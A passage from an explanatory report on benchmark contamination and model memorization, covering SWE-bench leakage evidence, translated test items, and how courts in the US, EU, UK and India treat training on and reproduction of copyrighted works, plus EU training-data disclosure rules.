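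4. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples it published.

All three models reproduced the human fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. The best evidence among the three published examples comes from Gemini, which received only the task's identifier and produced the correct change to a rule for valid usernames, including the line numbers. GPT-5.2 produced an exact two-line fix, but its prompt already said that the code shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. The model added only the same check for a missing password, which a programmer might well guess.

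Opus quoted word for word a comment and several lines that were in the project's public code until the human fix deleted them. The example therefore shows that Opus had trained on that code, but not that it had seen the fix or the benchmark.

OpenAI doesn't describe running the procedure on comparable fixes that the models could not have seen. That comparison is especially important because GPT-5 had the answers and could try to draw them out of each of the three models up to 15 times per task, for a total of up to 22,500 prompts. OpenAI reports that the same procedure found fewer and weaker cases on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, and no complete word-for-word fix. This suggests that the procedure doesn't succeed on just any task, but SWE-bench Pro is also public, its fixes may be harder to guess, and OpenAI gives no rates for either benchmark.

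*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) shows why controls matter. It tested whether models could name the file that needed fixing without seeing the project's file structure. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that they were up to 76% correct on the benchmark and up to 53% correct on files from outside it. Much of the apparent recall could therefore be guessing or general knowledge of how programmers name files. The remaining gap is some evidence that the models were familiar with the benchmark's projects, although the outside files may also have been harder to guess.

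OpenAI's evidence for single tasks ranges from strong to weak. It is harder to tell how much contamination raised the overall score. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's staff considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the problem description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included a remark that the parameter had probably been added in a later version of the software. If the model solved all 31 tasks through such knowledge, that knowledge raised its score by 6.2 points.

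Faulty tests make this problem worse. Of the benchmark's 500 tasks, OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 that an earlier model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82). Some tests require a function name that isn't in the task description. A model that has memorized the human fix can pass such a test, but a correct fix that uses a different name fails.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect on the score directly in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They disguised each project by renaming its files and functions, reordering and rewriting some of the code, and rewording the problem description, while keeping the task the same. The scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Rewording the description alone had little or no effect, while renaming alone lowered the scores of the three models tested by 6.0 to 7.4 points.

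The drop could simply mean that disguised code is harder to work with. To check this, they disguised 110 tasks created after the release of one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini, and its score stayed at 17.27%, or 19 solved tasks. But a drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide.

Even if changing the names in a project's code is a fair test, it measures familiarity with the project more than knowledge of the fix. In one case, a model took 37 actions to fix a bug in the web framework Django and 217 when the names had been changed, but it submitted the same fix both times. Programmers who know Django also work faster in it, and employers count that as experience. Whether this familiarity is contamination depends on whether the benchmark is meant to measure skill with popular software or with software in general.

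Chen and colleagues also tested recall by having human experts reveal each description piece by piece. They found clear signs of leakage in more than 65% of the tasks for every model, but for some models they found recall of the fix or the tests in only a little over 18%. The 65% figure includes tasks for which a model only named the right file or function, and Liang and colleagues' comparison suggests that models can often guess these.

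A solution can also leak without being in the training corpus, and searching the corpus would not detect such a leak. *Cross-Context Verification* cites earlier work in which 32.67% of successful fixes involved a solution that was already in the problem description or its comments. Models could also look up the human fix in the project's history, so Epoch AI deletes that part of the history before each test, according to the research group's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*.

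Anthropic excluded tasks that showed signs of memorization when it calculated headline scores for Claude Opus 4.7, but kept the rest of the benchmark, according to release notes cited in *SWE Atlas* (2026). *SWE Atlas* presents a newer coding benchmark and compares models' successful solutions with the human ones, which differed too much for the models to have recalled them word for word. A model could still have remembered how the human fix worked and written its own version.

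### Translated test items

A search for a test question's wording also misses versions of the question in another language. Of the duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues classified, 1.6% of those for CodeForces and 1.0% of those for MBPP were in a different human language from the test item. For MBPP, 7.9% were in a different programming language. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues reported in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) that translated test items can escape overlap searches and still inflate scores.

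The risk grows when developers translate training data on a large scale. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation of about 155 million English web documents into 36 languages. Many multilingual benchmarks are also translated from English. If one of the English documents contains a test question, the corpus and the Danish version of the benchmark will contain separate translations of it. These will seldom use exactly the same words, so an n-gram search in Danish could easily miss the match.

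Idahl and colleagues therefore searched the English documents before translation, looking for runs of 8 to 13 words from 32 benchmarks. They flagged 34,969 documents, about 0.02% of the total. This approach handles differences in translation, but it misses English paraphrases and copies of questions that were already in another language.

Two thirds of the flagged documents matched BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Many of these documents probably contain a passage but not the question about it. If the flood-wall article were one of the passages, a model trained on it might do better on the questions without having seen them or their answers. An n-gram rule does not distinguish this case from one in which the answers leaked.

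### Defining contamination by its effect

Counting matches in this way doesn't tell us which of them helped the model. Another definition counts a test item as contaminated only if exposure raised the model's score on it. For a question q,

effect(q) = P(correct | trained with the matching data) − P(correct | trained without it)

This applies the causal definition of membership to a model's answers instead of its prediction of a text. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) use the same idea in *Evaluation Data Contamination in LLMs* to choose between matching rules, judging each rule by whether models do better on the items it flags. A rule is too loose if it flags many items without any benefit to the model, and too strict if it leaves out items from which the model benefited. Idahl and colleagues, citing this work, note that the measured impact depends on the benchmark, the model and the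 detection method.

Comparing flagged with unflagged items requires no retraining, but the two groups may differ in difficulty. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a semantic duplicate. A model would therefore do better on the flagged problems even if it had learned nothing from the duplicates.

Retraining avoids this problem. Idahl and colleagues trained one model with 0.6 billion parameters on the English documents and another after removing the documents they had flagged. Neither model did consistently better on five benchmarks, so the researchers concluded that contamination didn't explain the good results of their translated data. They released the translations without removing the flagged documents.

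The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because those five benchmarks account for only 9% of the matches. They exclude BoolQ, which accounts for two thirds of the matches, and MMLU. The model was also small, and Bordt and Pawelczyk's planted questions raised accuracy by only about one point when each appeared four times. A larger model that trains on the leaked items more often could benefit even though this one did not.

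The effect-based definition can also give strange results for single items. In the MuSR experiment, training on half of the mysteries raised accuracy as much on the other half, so by this definition all of them were contaminated, including those with no version in the fine-tuning data. Training on the heavily altered ZebraLogic puzzles lowered accuracy, so by this definition they contaminated nothing, although each was equivalent to a test item. The definition works well for estimating how much the data raised a score, but it doesn't distinguish a model that saw the answers from one that learned the subject.

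### Is practice on equivalent problems cheating?

Students prepare for exams with past papers, and nobody calls that cheating unless they have seen the paper they are about to sit. Similarly, a model that has trained on thousands of list exercises should be able to flatten a list in a test, and someone who wants help with everyday programming has no reason to mind. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a broader version of this objection, that developers may reasonably aim to train models on every common task so that few are unfamiliar when people use them.

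They reply that developers who do this should say so, because readers usually take a benchmark score as evidence about problems unlike those in training. They also doubt that filling in gaps between known examples is as useful in practice as handling new kinds of problems. Their results support this concern most strongly for narrow puzzles. Few people need a model to solve MuSR's mysteries, so a gain of 20 points on them matters only if it reflects better reasoning elsewhere. The related benchmark was too weak to establish that it does.

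The disagreement is largely about what a score is supposed to measure. Equivalent exercises in the corpus don't make it false that a model can write basic Python functions, but they do undermine the claim that it can work out solutions to unfamiliar problems, even if no test item leaked word for word.

One developer may also prepare its model for a test more than another does. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" to mean using knowledge about the kind of task in a benchmark during training, without necessarily using the test items. They don't treat this as misconduct, but they argue that it distorts comparisons between models. They propose fine-tuning every model on the same task-relevant data before testing, so that all of them are similarly prepared.

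The FLUX pipeline shows how a developer can prepare a model for particular benchmarks while passing a contamination screen. It removes documents that share wording with the test questions of nine benchmarks, but it also uses a classifier that favours documents resembling those benchmarks' training questions. Benchmark makers publish training questions for models to learn from, so this breaks no rule. But FLUX's average lead of 1.44 points over the previous best pipeline may partly reflect better preparation for these tests, which makes it weaker evidence that the data would be better for other purposes.

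Training data can also suit a benchmark by accident. Idahl and colleagues found that models trained on their translated data did better on Norwegian versions of English tests, while models trained on original Norwegian text did better on Norwegian idioms and local quiz questions. Most of the multilingual benchmarks they examined were also closer in content to the translated documents than to the original texts. The translated data therefore prepared models well for translated tests, whether or not any test item had leaked.

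### What can a fresh or private test settle?

If test makers write their questions after a model's training has ended, or keep them private, the model can't have memorized those questions or their answers. This settles the narrow accusation that the model had seen them, but it doesn't rule out practice on equivalent problems. The unseen half of MuSR was in effect a fresh test for the fine-tuned model, which scored just as high there as on the mysteries it had practised. New MBPP-style exercises would have the same limitation, since the corpus probably already contains equivalents of most of them.

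A lower score on fresh questions doesn't prove that the old ones leaked, because the new ones may be harder. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.27% of the newer tasks, but nobody matched the two sets for difficulty. Researchers who compared tasks from before and after a model's training cutoff have not always found signs of contamination. *BenchChecker* (2026) cites recent security benchmarks in which the cutoff made only a limited difference.

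Public tests also don't stay fresh for long. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and the news site The Decoder reports that top scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, but did not name another replacement. If that estimate holds for the public tasks, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have guessed unstated requirements, remembered the original fixes, or passed because some tests were too lenient.

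A private test avoids some of these problems, but outsiders then have to trust its owner's account of the questions and the grading. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend showing that a model's ability extends beyond one type of question by also reporting a related benchmark, one on which the model already scores well above chance. If training raises the main score but not the related one, the model has probably learned that particular kind of test.

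## What counts as use of a work in a copyright dispute?

Copyright gives the owner of a work control over certain acts, above all copying it. A newspaper that sues an AI developer over the flood-wall article therefore has to identify an act of copying. Copies can appear in the developer's data, the model and the chatbot's answers, and each place corresponds to a different sense of "seen".

| Where the copy might be | What the newspaper has to show | Closest sense of "seen" |
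|---|---|---|
| The developer's data | The developer downloaded or stored the article | The article is in the training corpus |
| The model | The parameters hold enough of the article to reproduce it | The model memorized the article |
| An answer | The answer repeats the article's wording, and not by coincidence | The article caused the output |

Whether a newspaper article was used can have different answers for the training data, the model and the model's output. If the article was in the corpus once and left no recoverable trace in the model, the newspaper may have a claim about the data but not about the model. If a chatbot finds the article through web search, its response can copy the article even though the model never trained on it.

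Copying is also not always infringement. In the United States, fair use permits some copying without a licence, depending largely on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. The European Union has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text to find patterns and trends.

### Copying to build the corpus

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI, most of them about training. They note that the developers in the US training cases concede that their training data contain copies and defend the copying as fair use. The parties therefore seldom dispute whether a work was in the training data, and the judges have ruled on the copying itself.

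In 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta that copying books to train language models was fair use. The Kadrey judge stressed that the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. According to the Mass Law Blog, the harm that concerned him most was that a model can generate millions of competing works. That harm doesn't depend on whether the model can recite any particular book, or on whether one book made a measurable difference to the model.

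Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence had the opposite outcome. ROSS had used summaries of legal points from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service, to train a rival search tool. The trial court rejected the fair-use defence in 2025, mainly because ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in September 2026, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports. In all three cases, the relevant act was copying the works to train on them.

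The judge in Bartz also separately considered Anthropic's storage of more than seven million pirated books, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over them, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*. To qualify for payment, a book had to be in the copies of two pirate libraries that Anthropic had downloaded. It also needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and a timely US copyright registration.

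None of these conditions concerns training. A pirated book could qualify even if Anthropic had never trained a model on it, and being in the training corpus did not make a book eligible if Anthropic had only bought and scanned it. The authors therefore needed a list of downloaded files, and a membership test would not have helped them.

### Articles that a chatbot finds by searching

Two publishers have sued over training using evidence that mostly concerned web search, which is situation (e). On 24 July 2026, the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI's request for an interim order against OpenAI. According to Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, the court held that storing ANI's articles electronically during training, even temporarily, was a reproduction. It also held, provisionally, that an exception for private use and research covered this storage.

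That finding rested on OpenAI's admission that it had stored ANI's works at least temporarily. ANI's examples could not have shown this because they dated from after the models' training cutoffs, which the court recorded as April 2022 for GPT-4 and April 2024 for GPT-4o. The answers ANI submitted looked like the results of live searches, so they were not evidence of memorization. The court also found them too different from ANI's wording to infringe. It left memorization for trial.

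The other case, Like Company v Google, is the first on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, complains that Google trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and that the chatbot reproduced them in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. The Hungarian court asked about both the training and the reproduction, according to the Court of Justice's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

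On 3 November 2026, the court's adviser, Maciej Szpunar, recommended rejecting the questions about training. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he finds nothing to support the assumption that Google trained the models on Like Company's articles. He adds that training isn't an "online use" of a press publication, the kind of use the publishers' special right covers. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* had already called the link between the training question and the facts of the case spurious at best.

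Szpunar nevertheless takes the provisional view that training involves acts of reproduction. He also advises that a chatbot's fetching and reuse of articles in real time can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. His opinion doesn't bind the judges, who will rule later. If they follow it, Like Company could win without showing that any model trained on its articles.

### Two courts on whether a model contains a copy

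In November 2025, courts in Munich and London ruled a week apart on whether a trained model can itself be an infringing copy.

The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which represents composers, songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI in November 2024, as RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* reports. The two sides agreed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics, so the court didn't have to infer membership. They disagreed about whether the models contained copies of them.

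GEMA's main evidence was that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics in response to simple requests for the text or refrain of a named song. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. It drew on technical research to conclude that the model's parameters held the lyrics in retrievable form. The court held that this counted as reproduction, because EU law covers reproduction "by any means and in any form". GEMA did not have to identify which parameters encoded which song.

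On 11 November 2025, the court ruled that the memorized lyrics and the chatbot's answers each infringed copyright. It accepted that the exception for text and data mining can cover building the corpus. But according to IRIS Merlin, a European legal newsletter, the court thought the exception clearly did not cover the memorized lyrics, so it saw no need to refer the point to the Court of Justice. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026.

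The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the British company Stability AI. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, accused Stability of training it on Getty's pictures. Tobitt (2025) reports in Press Gazette that Getty withdrew this claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

Getty then relied on a rule against importing or dealing in an "infringing copy" made elsewhere. It argued that making the model's parameters would have infringed its copyright if Stability had done it in the UK (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). On this argument, the model could be an infringing copy even if it contained none of the pictures.

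On 4 November 2025, in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled that the finished model was not an infringing copy because it stored none of Getty's pictures. She accepted that exposure to the pictures had changed the model's parameters during training. In a passage quoted by IRIS Merlin (2026), she described the parameters as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training.

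Under Getty's argument, training on any picture could have made a model an infringing copy in the UK, even if the model couldn't reproduce the picture. The judge instead required the model to contain the picture. In December 2025, she gave Getty permission to appeal because, as Mondaq reports, no court had previously considered what "infringing copy" means for an AI model.

The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the courts had different evidence. In Munich, the chatbot had recited the disputed works. The IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* points out that the London ruling rested on complex findings of fact, including on memorization, and on concessions by Getty. A single court could hold, without contradiction, that a model contains the works it can recite but not every work it was trained on.

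The London judge's general description of the parameters is harder to accept. Carlini (2025) shows a picture from Stable Diffusion's training data beside the near-copy that his team extracted from the model. The near-copy shows that a model can store more than general patterns, though it doesn't show that Stable Diffusion stored any of Getty's pictures. Carlini worries that lawyers cite his papers as evidence both that models violate copyright and that they do not.

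### From exact lyrics to recognizable songs

The Munich court returned to the question on 31 July 2026, in a case GEMA brought against Suno, a company whose model generates music. The case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that Suno denied copying the songs directly but admitted using some music, including "Forever Young", during development. The court ruled largely in GEMA's favor, but that ruling wasn't final either.

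In the earlier case, the court had said the model took over the lyrics completely. This time it did not require an exact copy. According to Conventus Law, it held that a model memorizes a work when its parameters take over at least part of the content itself, beyond the patterns a model normally extracts. Because audio models discard detail by design, the court gave more weight to what the model had kept than to how much.

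Suno also argued that its model was too small to contain its training data. The court replied that GEMA's claim concerned only six songs, and that research links memorization to how often a work occurs in the data. A model far too small to store its whole corpus can still store works that occur hundreds of times in that corpus, as the flood-wall article does in situation (d).

Extending the legal definition from exact to partial copies brings it closer to the near-duplicate rules that researchers use, but it still has no numerical tolerance. The court's distinction between a song's content and its patterns will be hard to apply to a melody that resembles many others.

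*Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that the OpenAI ruling treats latent statistics as fixed copies, and that the mere possibility of reconstructing a work should not be enough. The second point doesn't fit the evidence well, since ordinary requests produced the lyrics. But it does identify a gap in the rule, because the court's reasoning gives little guidance on whether the model still contains a copy if reconstruction takes a million attempts or a prompt that already contains most of the text.

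### Why a model that memorizes might be a copy

*The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) makes the most developed argument for the Munich view. It defines memorization for lawyers: a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece.

Each part of the definition excludes some cases. A model has not memorized the article if it can report why the flood wall failed but can't reproduce the wording, or if it reproduces only one stock phrase, which isn't a substantial portion. A picture of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident isn't evidence of memorization because it copies no particular training image, although it might infringe copyright in the character.

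Counting "near-exact" copies also matters in practice. When the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it submitted a long passage about New York's taxi industry that GPT-4 had reproduced from one of its articles. The model had dropped the word "signature" before "yellow cabs" and later left out two sentences about the city's mayors. The passage would not count as memorized if the whole of it had to match exactly, but Cooper and Grimmelmann present it as a memorized text.

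Cooper and Grimmelmann's legal argument starts from the US Copyright Act, which defines copies as objects from which someone can perceive, reproduce or otherwise communicate a work, if necessary with a machine. A hard drive that holds a film is therefore a copy of the film, although nobody can see the film by looking at the drive. If someone can get a substantial part of an article out of a model, the model is a copy of the article in the same sense. They take no position on whether such a copy infringes, since it might be fair use or licensed.

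They compare current doubts about models with a dispute over player pianos. In 1908, the US Supreme Court held that a perforated piano roll was not a copy of the music because it was part of a machine and people could not read it as they read sheet music. Congress changed the law the next year. They argue that how a machine encodes a work has been irrelevant since then.

This also answers a US judge's objection in Kadrey that the model is not similar to Sarah Silverman's book, since a drive can hold a film without resembling it. But the judge was discussing the claim that a model is an adaptation of every book it trained on, which US courts have generally rejected. Cooper and Grimmelmann's claim covers only the works a model has memorized.

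The economist Tyler Cowen made a different objection to the Times's case. He wrote that with a precise enough method of measuring a toothpick and converting its length into text, one could read the day's lead article off it. But the measuring instructions would have to contain the article. Cooper and Grimmelmann imagine a model that can output any text because it repeats its prompt, even though it has memorized nothing. By contrast, if the newspaper types the first 50 words of the flood-wall article and the model continues with the next 300, those 300 words didn't come from the prompt.

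Another objection is that the Copyright Act's section on remedies lists infringing copies separately from "plates, molds, matrices" and other articles used to make copies, and a model might belong in the second category. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that this category also includes photographic negatives and master tapes, and that no court would let someone escape liability by selling the negative instead of the print.

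That answer works well for a negative, which always yields the same picture, but less well for a model. Cooper and Grimmelmann acknowledge some of the differences. An image file opens without further information from the user and produces the same image each time. A model's parameters store many works in overlapping form, with no index, and the user has to find a prompt that retrieves the right one. Cooper and Grimmelmann consider these differences irrelevant under the Act because a person can still obtain the work, but they don't settle how much difficulty is allowed.

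### Does a copy have to be easy to extract?

Lemley and Cooper predict that US courts will find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. The courts have not yet decided this, and the statute gives little guidance.

*Panel 5 (2026)*, the published notes from a Berkeley symposium in April 2026, reports that Cooper set out the argument there. Most language models choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can give different outputs. The nearest precedents involve things that change. A US court held that a wildflower garden in Chicago was too changeable to count as a fixed work. Video games put together scenes from a limited set of options. One decision concerned levels that users had built for a game, and Cooper doesn't think those levels were already in the game, just as *War and Peace* isn't in Microsoft Word, although someone could type it there.

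Suppose a model produces a passage once in a thousand attempts. If that passage is stored in the model, Cooper asked, are the other 999 outputs stored there too? Treating every possible output as a stored copy would give more copies than there are atoms in the universe. He concluded that ease of extraction is the most workable test of whether a model stores a passage, though he wasn't entirely happy with that answer.

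The comparison with the 999 other outputs understates how unusual the memorized passage is. A 50-token passage that appears once in a thousand attempts has about 10¹⁸ times the probability that Cooper and colleagues required to count a passage of *The Da Vinci Code* as memorized. The other outputs may each be no more likely than any other fluent text, whereas training has made this one much more likely. This is a good reason to say that the model has memorized the passage, but it doesn't show that copyright law should treat the model as a copy.

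A rule based on how easily a passage can be extracted would also require courts to decide how to measure effort and whose effort counts. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the passage, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing it at least once. A company can automate that cheaply, while an ordinary reader would give up after a few tries. The reader would also need the original to recognize the correct output, and would then have little reason to extract it.

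The answer could also change while the model's parameters stay the same. Cooper mentioned research by Jane Ginsburg and others in which further training on public domain books brought out copyrighted books that a model had memorized earlier. If such a method became routine, a model that was not a copy one year could become one the next. This is a serious drawback for a company that has to decide whether it may distribute a model.

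The easy-extraction rule would at least require evidence about each work. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorization of 50 books in 17 models and found that it varied by model and by book. The startup newsletter Writers Bloc, summarizing Lemley and Cooper's article, gives the example of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce almost all of the first Harry Potter book, but thousands of attempts to extract Kadrey's novel failed, even though it was in the training data. Under the rule, Kadrey could complain that Meta copied his book for training, but not that this model contains it.

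Lemley and Cooper dislike the consequences of their prediction. If a model contains a copy of a book, anyone who copies the model also copies the book, even if nobody prompts the model for it. According to Writers Bloc, they point out that this exposes developers who release their models for download to more liability than those who offer them only through a chatbot. They would prefer Congress to limit liability to copies that people can perceive. Failing that, courts could disregard copies nobody can extract, as they disregard trivial copying or the brief internal copies that streaming services make.

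According to the article's disclosure, Lemley has represented Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI in some of these cases but had no clients as of July 2026. His past work is a reason to examine the article's policy proposals carefully. Its prediction about courts has some independent support. The Munich court relied on simple prompts, and the Delhi court cited that fact when it distinguished the Munich case from ANI's, in which even prompts designed to extract the text had failed.

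### Access, similarity and independent creation

Defendants in copyright cases seldom admit copying, so US courts accept indirect proof. The claimant shows that the defendant had access to the work, meaning a reasonable opportunity to see or hear it, and that the two works are similar enough to suggest copying. To win, the claimant must also show that the works are substantially similar in the parts that copyright protects.

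Access doesn't require the defendant to remember the work. In 1976, a US court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the Chiffons' "He's So Fine" when he wrote "My Sweet Lord". But independent creation is a complete defence. If two photographers independently take the same picture of the broken flood wall, neither has copied the other.

Membership in the training corpus is the nearest equivalent of access for a model. It is stronger evidence than an opportunity to see the text, because the training program processed it. The text in the corpus doesn't have to match the original exactly, since someone who copies from a reprint still copies the original author's words.

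Substantial similarity has no equivalent among the matching rules researchers use. US courts judge it by how an ordinary observer would react to the two works, not by the number of shared words alone. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite a court that found "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug enough to infringe copyright in the film, and another that denied protection to the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant". In Infopaq (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that even an 11-word extract from a newspaper article can be a reproduction if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. The 13-word rule OpenAI used for GPT-3 would miss an extract that short, while a seven-word rule would match a lot of text that nobody owns.

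A syndicated copy of the flood-wall article with a few changed sentences is an easy case, because most of the newspaper's wording survives. A paraphrase is harder because copyright doesn't protect facts, so another outlet may report the cause of the failure, the dates and the names in its own words. The Delhi court made this point about ANI's reports, observing that some factual overlap is unavoidable in news. The paraphrase infringes only if it also takes something original, such as the article's distinctive structure or way of telling the story.

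A definition of membership based on content would count too much as copying in news and might count too little in fiction. A sequel with new events can copy a protected character without being a semantic duplicate of any earlier book. A translation of a novel needs the copyright owner's permission even though it may share no n-gram with the original.

ROSS shows that rewritten training data can still count as copies. The company trained on legal questions and answers that a contractor's lawyers had written using Westlaw's summaries, rather than on the summaries themselves. The trial court compared the questions with the summaries and with the judicial opinions that both were based on. It inferred that the lawyers had copied a summary when a question was clearly closer to the summary than to the opinion. The opinion served as a control for similarity that the shared subject matter could explain.

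The table applies these rules to the newspaper's article. The last column assumes that US courts adopt the easy-extraction rule.

| Situation | Do the training data copy the newspaper's protected expression? | Does the model contain a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The article, once | Yes | Probably not |
| (b) A syndicated copy with edits | Yes, in the wording that survives | Probably not, unless many outlets ran it |
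| (c) A paraphrase | Usually not, if it takes only facts | No |
| (d) The article, in many copies | Yes | Quite possibly |
| (e) Web search only | No | No, but an answer may copy the article |

Independent creation raises a counterfactual question: would the same output have appeared if the model had never had access to the work? Software companies have long prepared for this question with "clean rooms", in which programmers who have never seen a competitor's code write a program that does the same job. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room (2025)* turns the practice into a mathematical guarantee for generative models. A training procedure is (κ, β)-clean if, for every user,

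if P(user copies in the clean room) ≤ β, then P(user copies in the real world) ≤ κ

Suppose β is one in a million and κ is one in a thousand. If a user's requests have at most a one-in-a-million chance of leading to copying in the clean room, they have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so with the real model. The guarantee doesn't cover someone who pastes the flood-wall article into the prompt and asks for it back, because that person would get a copy in the clean room too.

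This is close to the causal definition of membership, applied to outputs, and near-duplicates cause the same difficulty. If the clean room leaves out the newspaper's page but keeps the syndicated copies, the model there can still recite the article, and the recitation would look like independent creation. It would not be independent creation in law, because the words come from the newspaper's reporter. The clean room therefore has to leave out the copies too.

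### What a membership test can prove for a claimant

None of the rulings described here depended on a statistical membership test. The developers conceded that they had copied the works, or the claimants had records or text that a model had recited. A test becomes useful when a developer denies having used a work or refuses to say whether it did.

A positive result usually can't distinguish the article from its near-duplicates. It is often still sufficient for copyright, because a near-duplicate contains most of the same protected expression. It would not be sufficient if the dispute were about permission, because the developer might have licensed the syndicated copy from a partner entitled to license it. It also would not have helped an author claim a share of the Bartz settlement, which depended on where Anthropic got the book. In those cases, the rights holder needs the developer's records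 or a marker placed in only one version.

The newspaper also has to check what the test detected. If the passage with the strongest result is a long quotation from the mayor, the developer could have got it from the article or from another outlet's report of the same speech. The mayor's words also aren't the newspaper's own expression.

To show that the model contains a copy of an article, the newspaper would have to extract a substantial passage from it, and under Lemley and Cooper's rule it would have to do so without much effort. Low loss on the article doesn't show this, and neither does a positive test on a whole archive.

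When an answer repeats several hundred words of the article, the repeated text is usually better evidence of copying than any test score. A membership test helps most when the answer resembles the article without reciting it, because the test can establish access and weaken a defence of independent creation. A negative result doesn't establish independent creation, since most tests miss most of the texts a model was trained on.

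No test bears on whether the copying was fair. The plaintiffs in Kadrey lacked evidence about the market for their books, and proof that Meta had trained on the books would not have supplied it. For a newspaper that can't get the developer to admit anything, a positive result may be most useful early in the case, to persuade a judge to order the developer to open its training data to inspection.

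## What must a developer disclose under data-transparency rules?

Two disclosure laws now apply to the large developers, one in the European Union and one in California. California's law requires them to describe their training corpus by dataset, and the EU's by dataset and web domain. Neither requires them to disclose single articles, so a newspaper can't use these laws to make a developer admit it trained on the flood-wall article.

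### The EU's summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. Providers must fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). According to the Act's preamble, the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, enforce their rights.

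The form covers all stages of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. It doesn't require developers to report text that a model processes only while answering, unless the model learns from it, so it leaves out situation (e). Developers list a domain only if they trained on content from it, so pages they downloaded and then filtered out don't count. The required disclosures depend on the source of the data.

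| Source | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each "large" dataset and a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages the developer crawled | The crawlers' names, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
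| Users' data | Which products and services it came from |
| Synthetic data | The names of marketed models that generated it, and information about any others |
| Anything else, such as digitized books | A description |

A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens of public text, it would not have to name a dataset of 300 billion tokens. At 37 words per 50 tokens, such a dataset could hold more than 270 million articles as long as the flood-wall report.

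The domain list has a larger gap because it covers only pages that the developer crawled itself or had crawled on its behalf. Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset, so a developer that got the flood-wall article from it names the archive and not the newspaper's website. Small and medium-sized companies also list fewer domains, the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower.

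For synthetic data from a model that is on the market, the developer only has to name the model and link to that model's summary, if there is one. For data from any other model, such as an unreleased one of its own, the developer must also describe what the model was trained on, if it knows this and rights holders may need the information. The Commission wants to stop developers from using generated text to avoid the other sections. But the form doesn't specify whether a developer must list a domain if it trained only on a model's rewrites of that domain's pages, so a developer that paraphrased the newspaper's archive could argue that it doesn't have to list the newspaper's domain.

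The European Commission explicitly decided against requiring developers to disclose individual works, because that would go beyond a summary. Its AI Office, which enforces these rules, will not check whether a developer used specific content. The Commission recommends that, when a rights holder asks, developers say whether they trained on protected content from an unlisted domain. Answering is voluntary, and the answer would concern a website, not an article.

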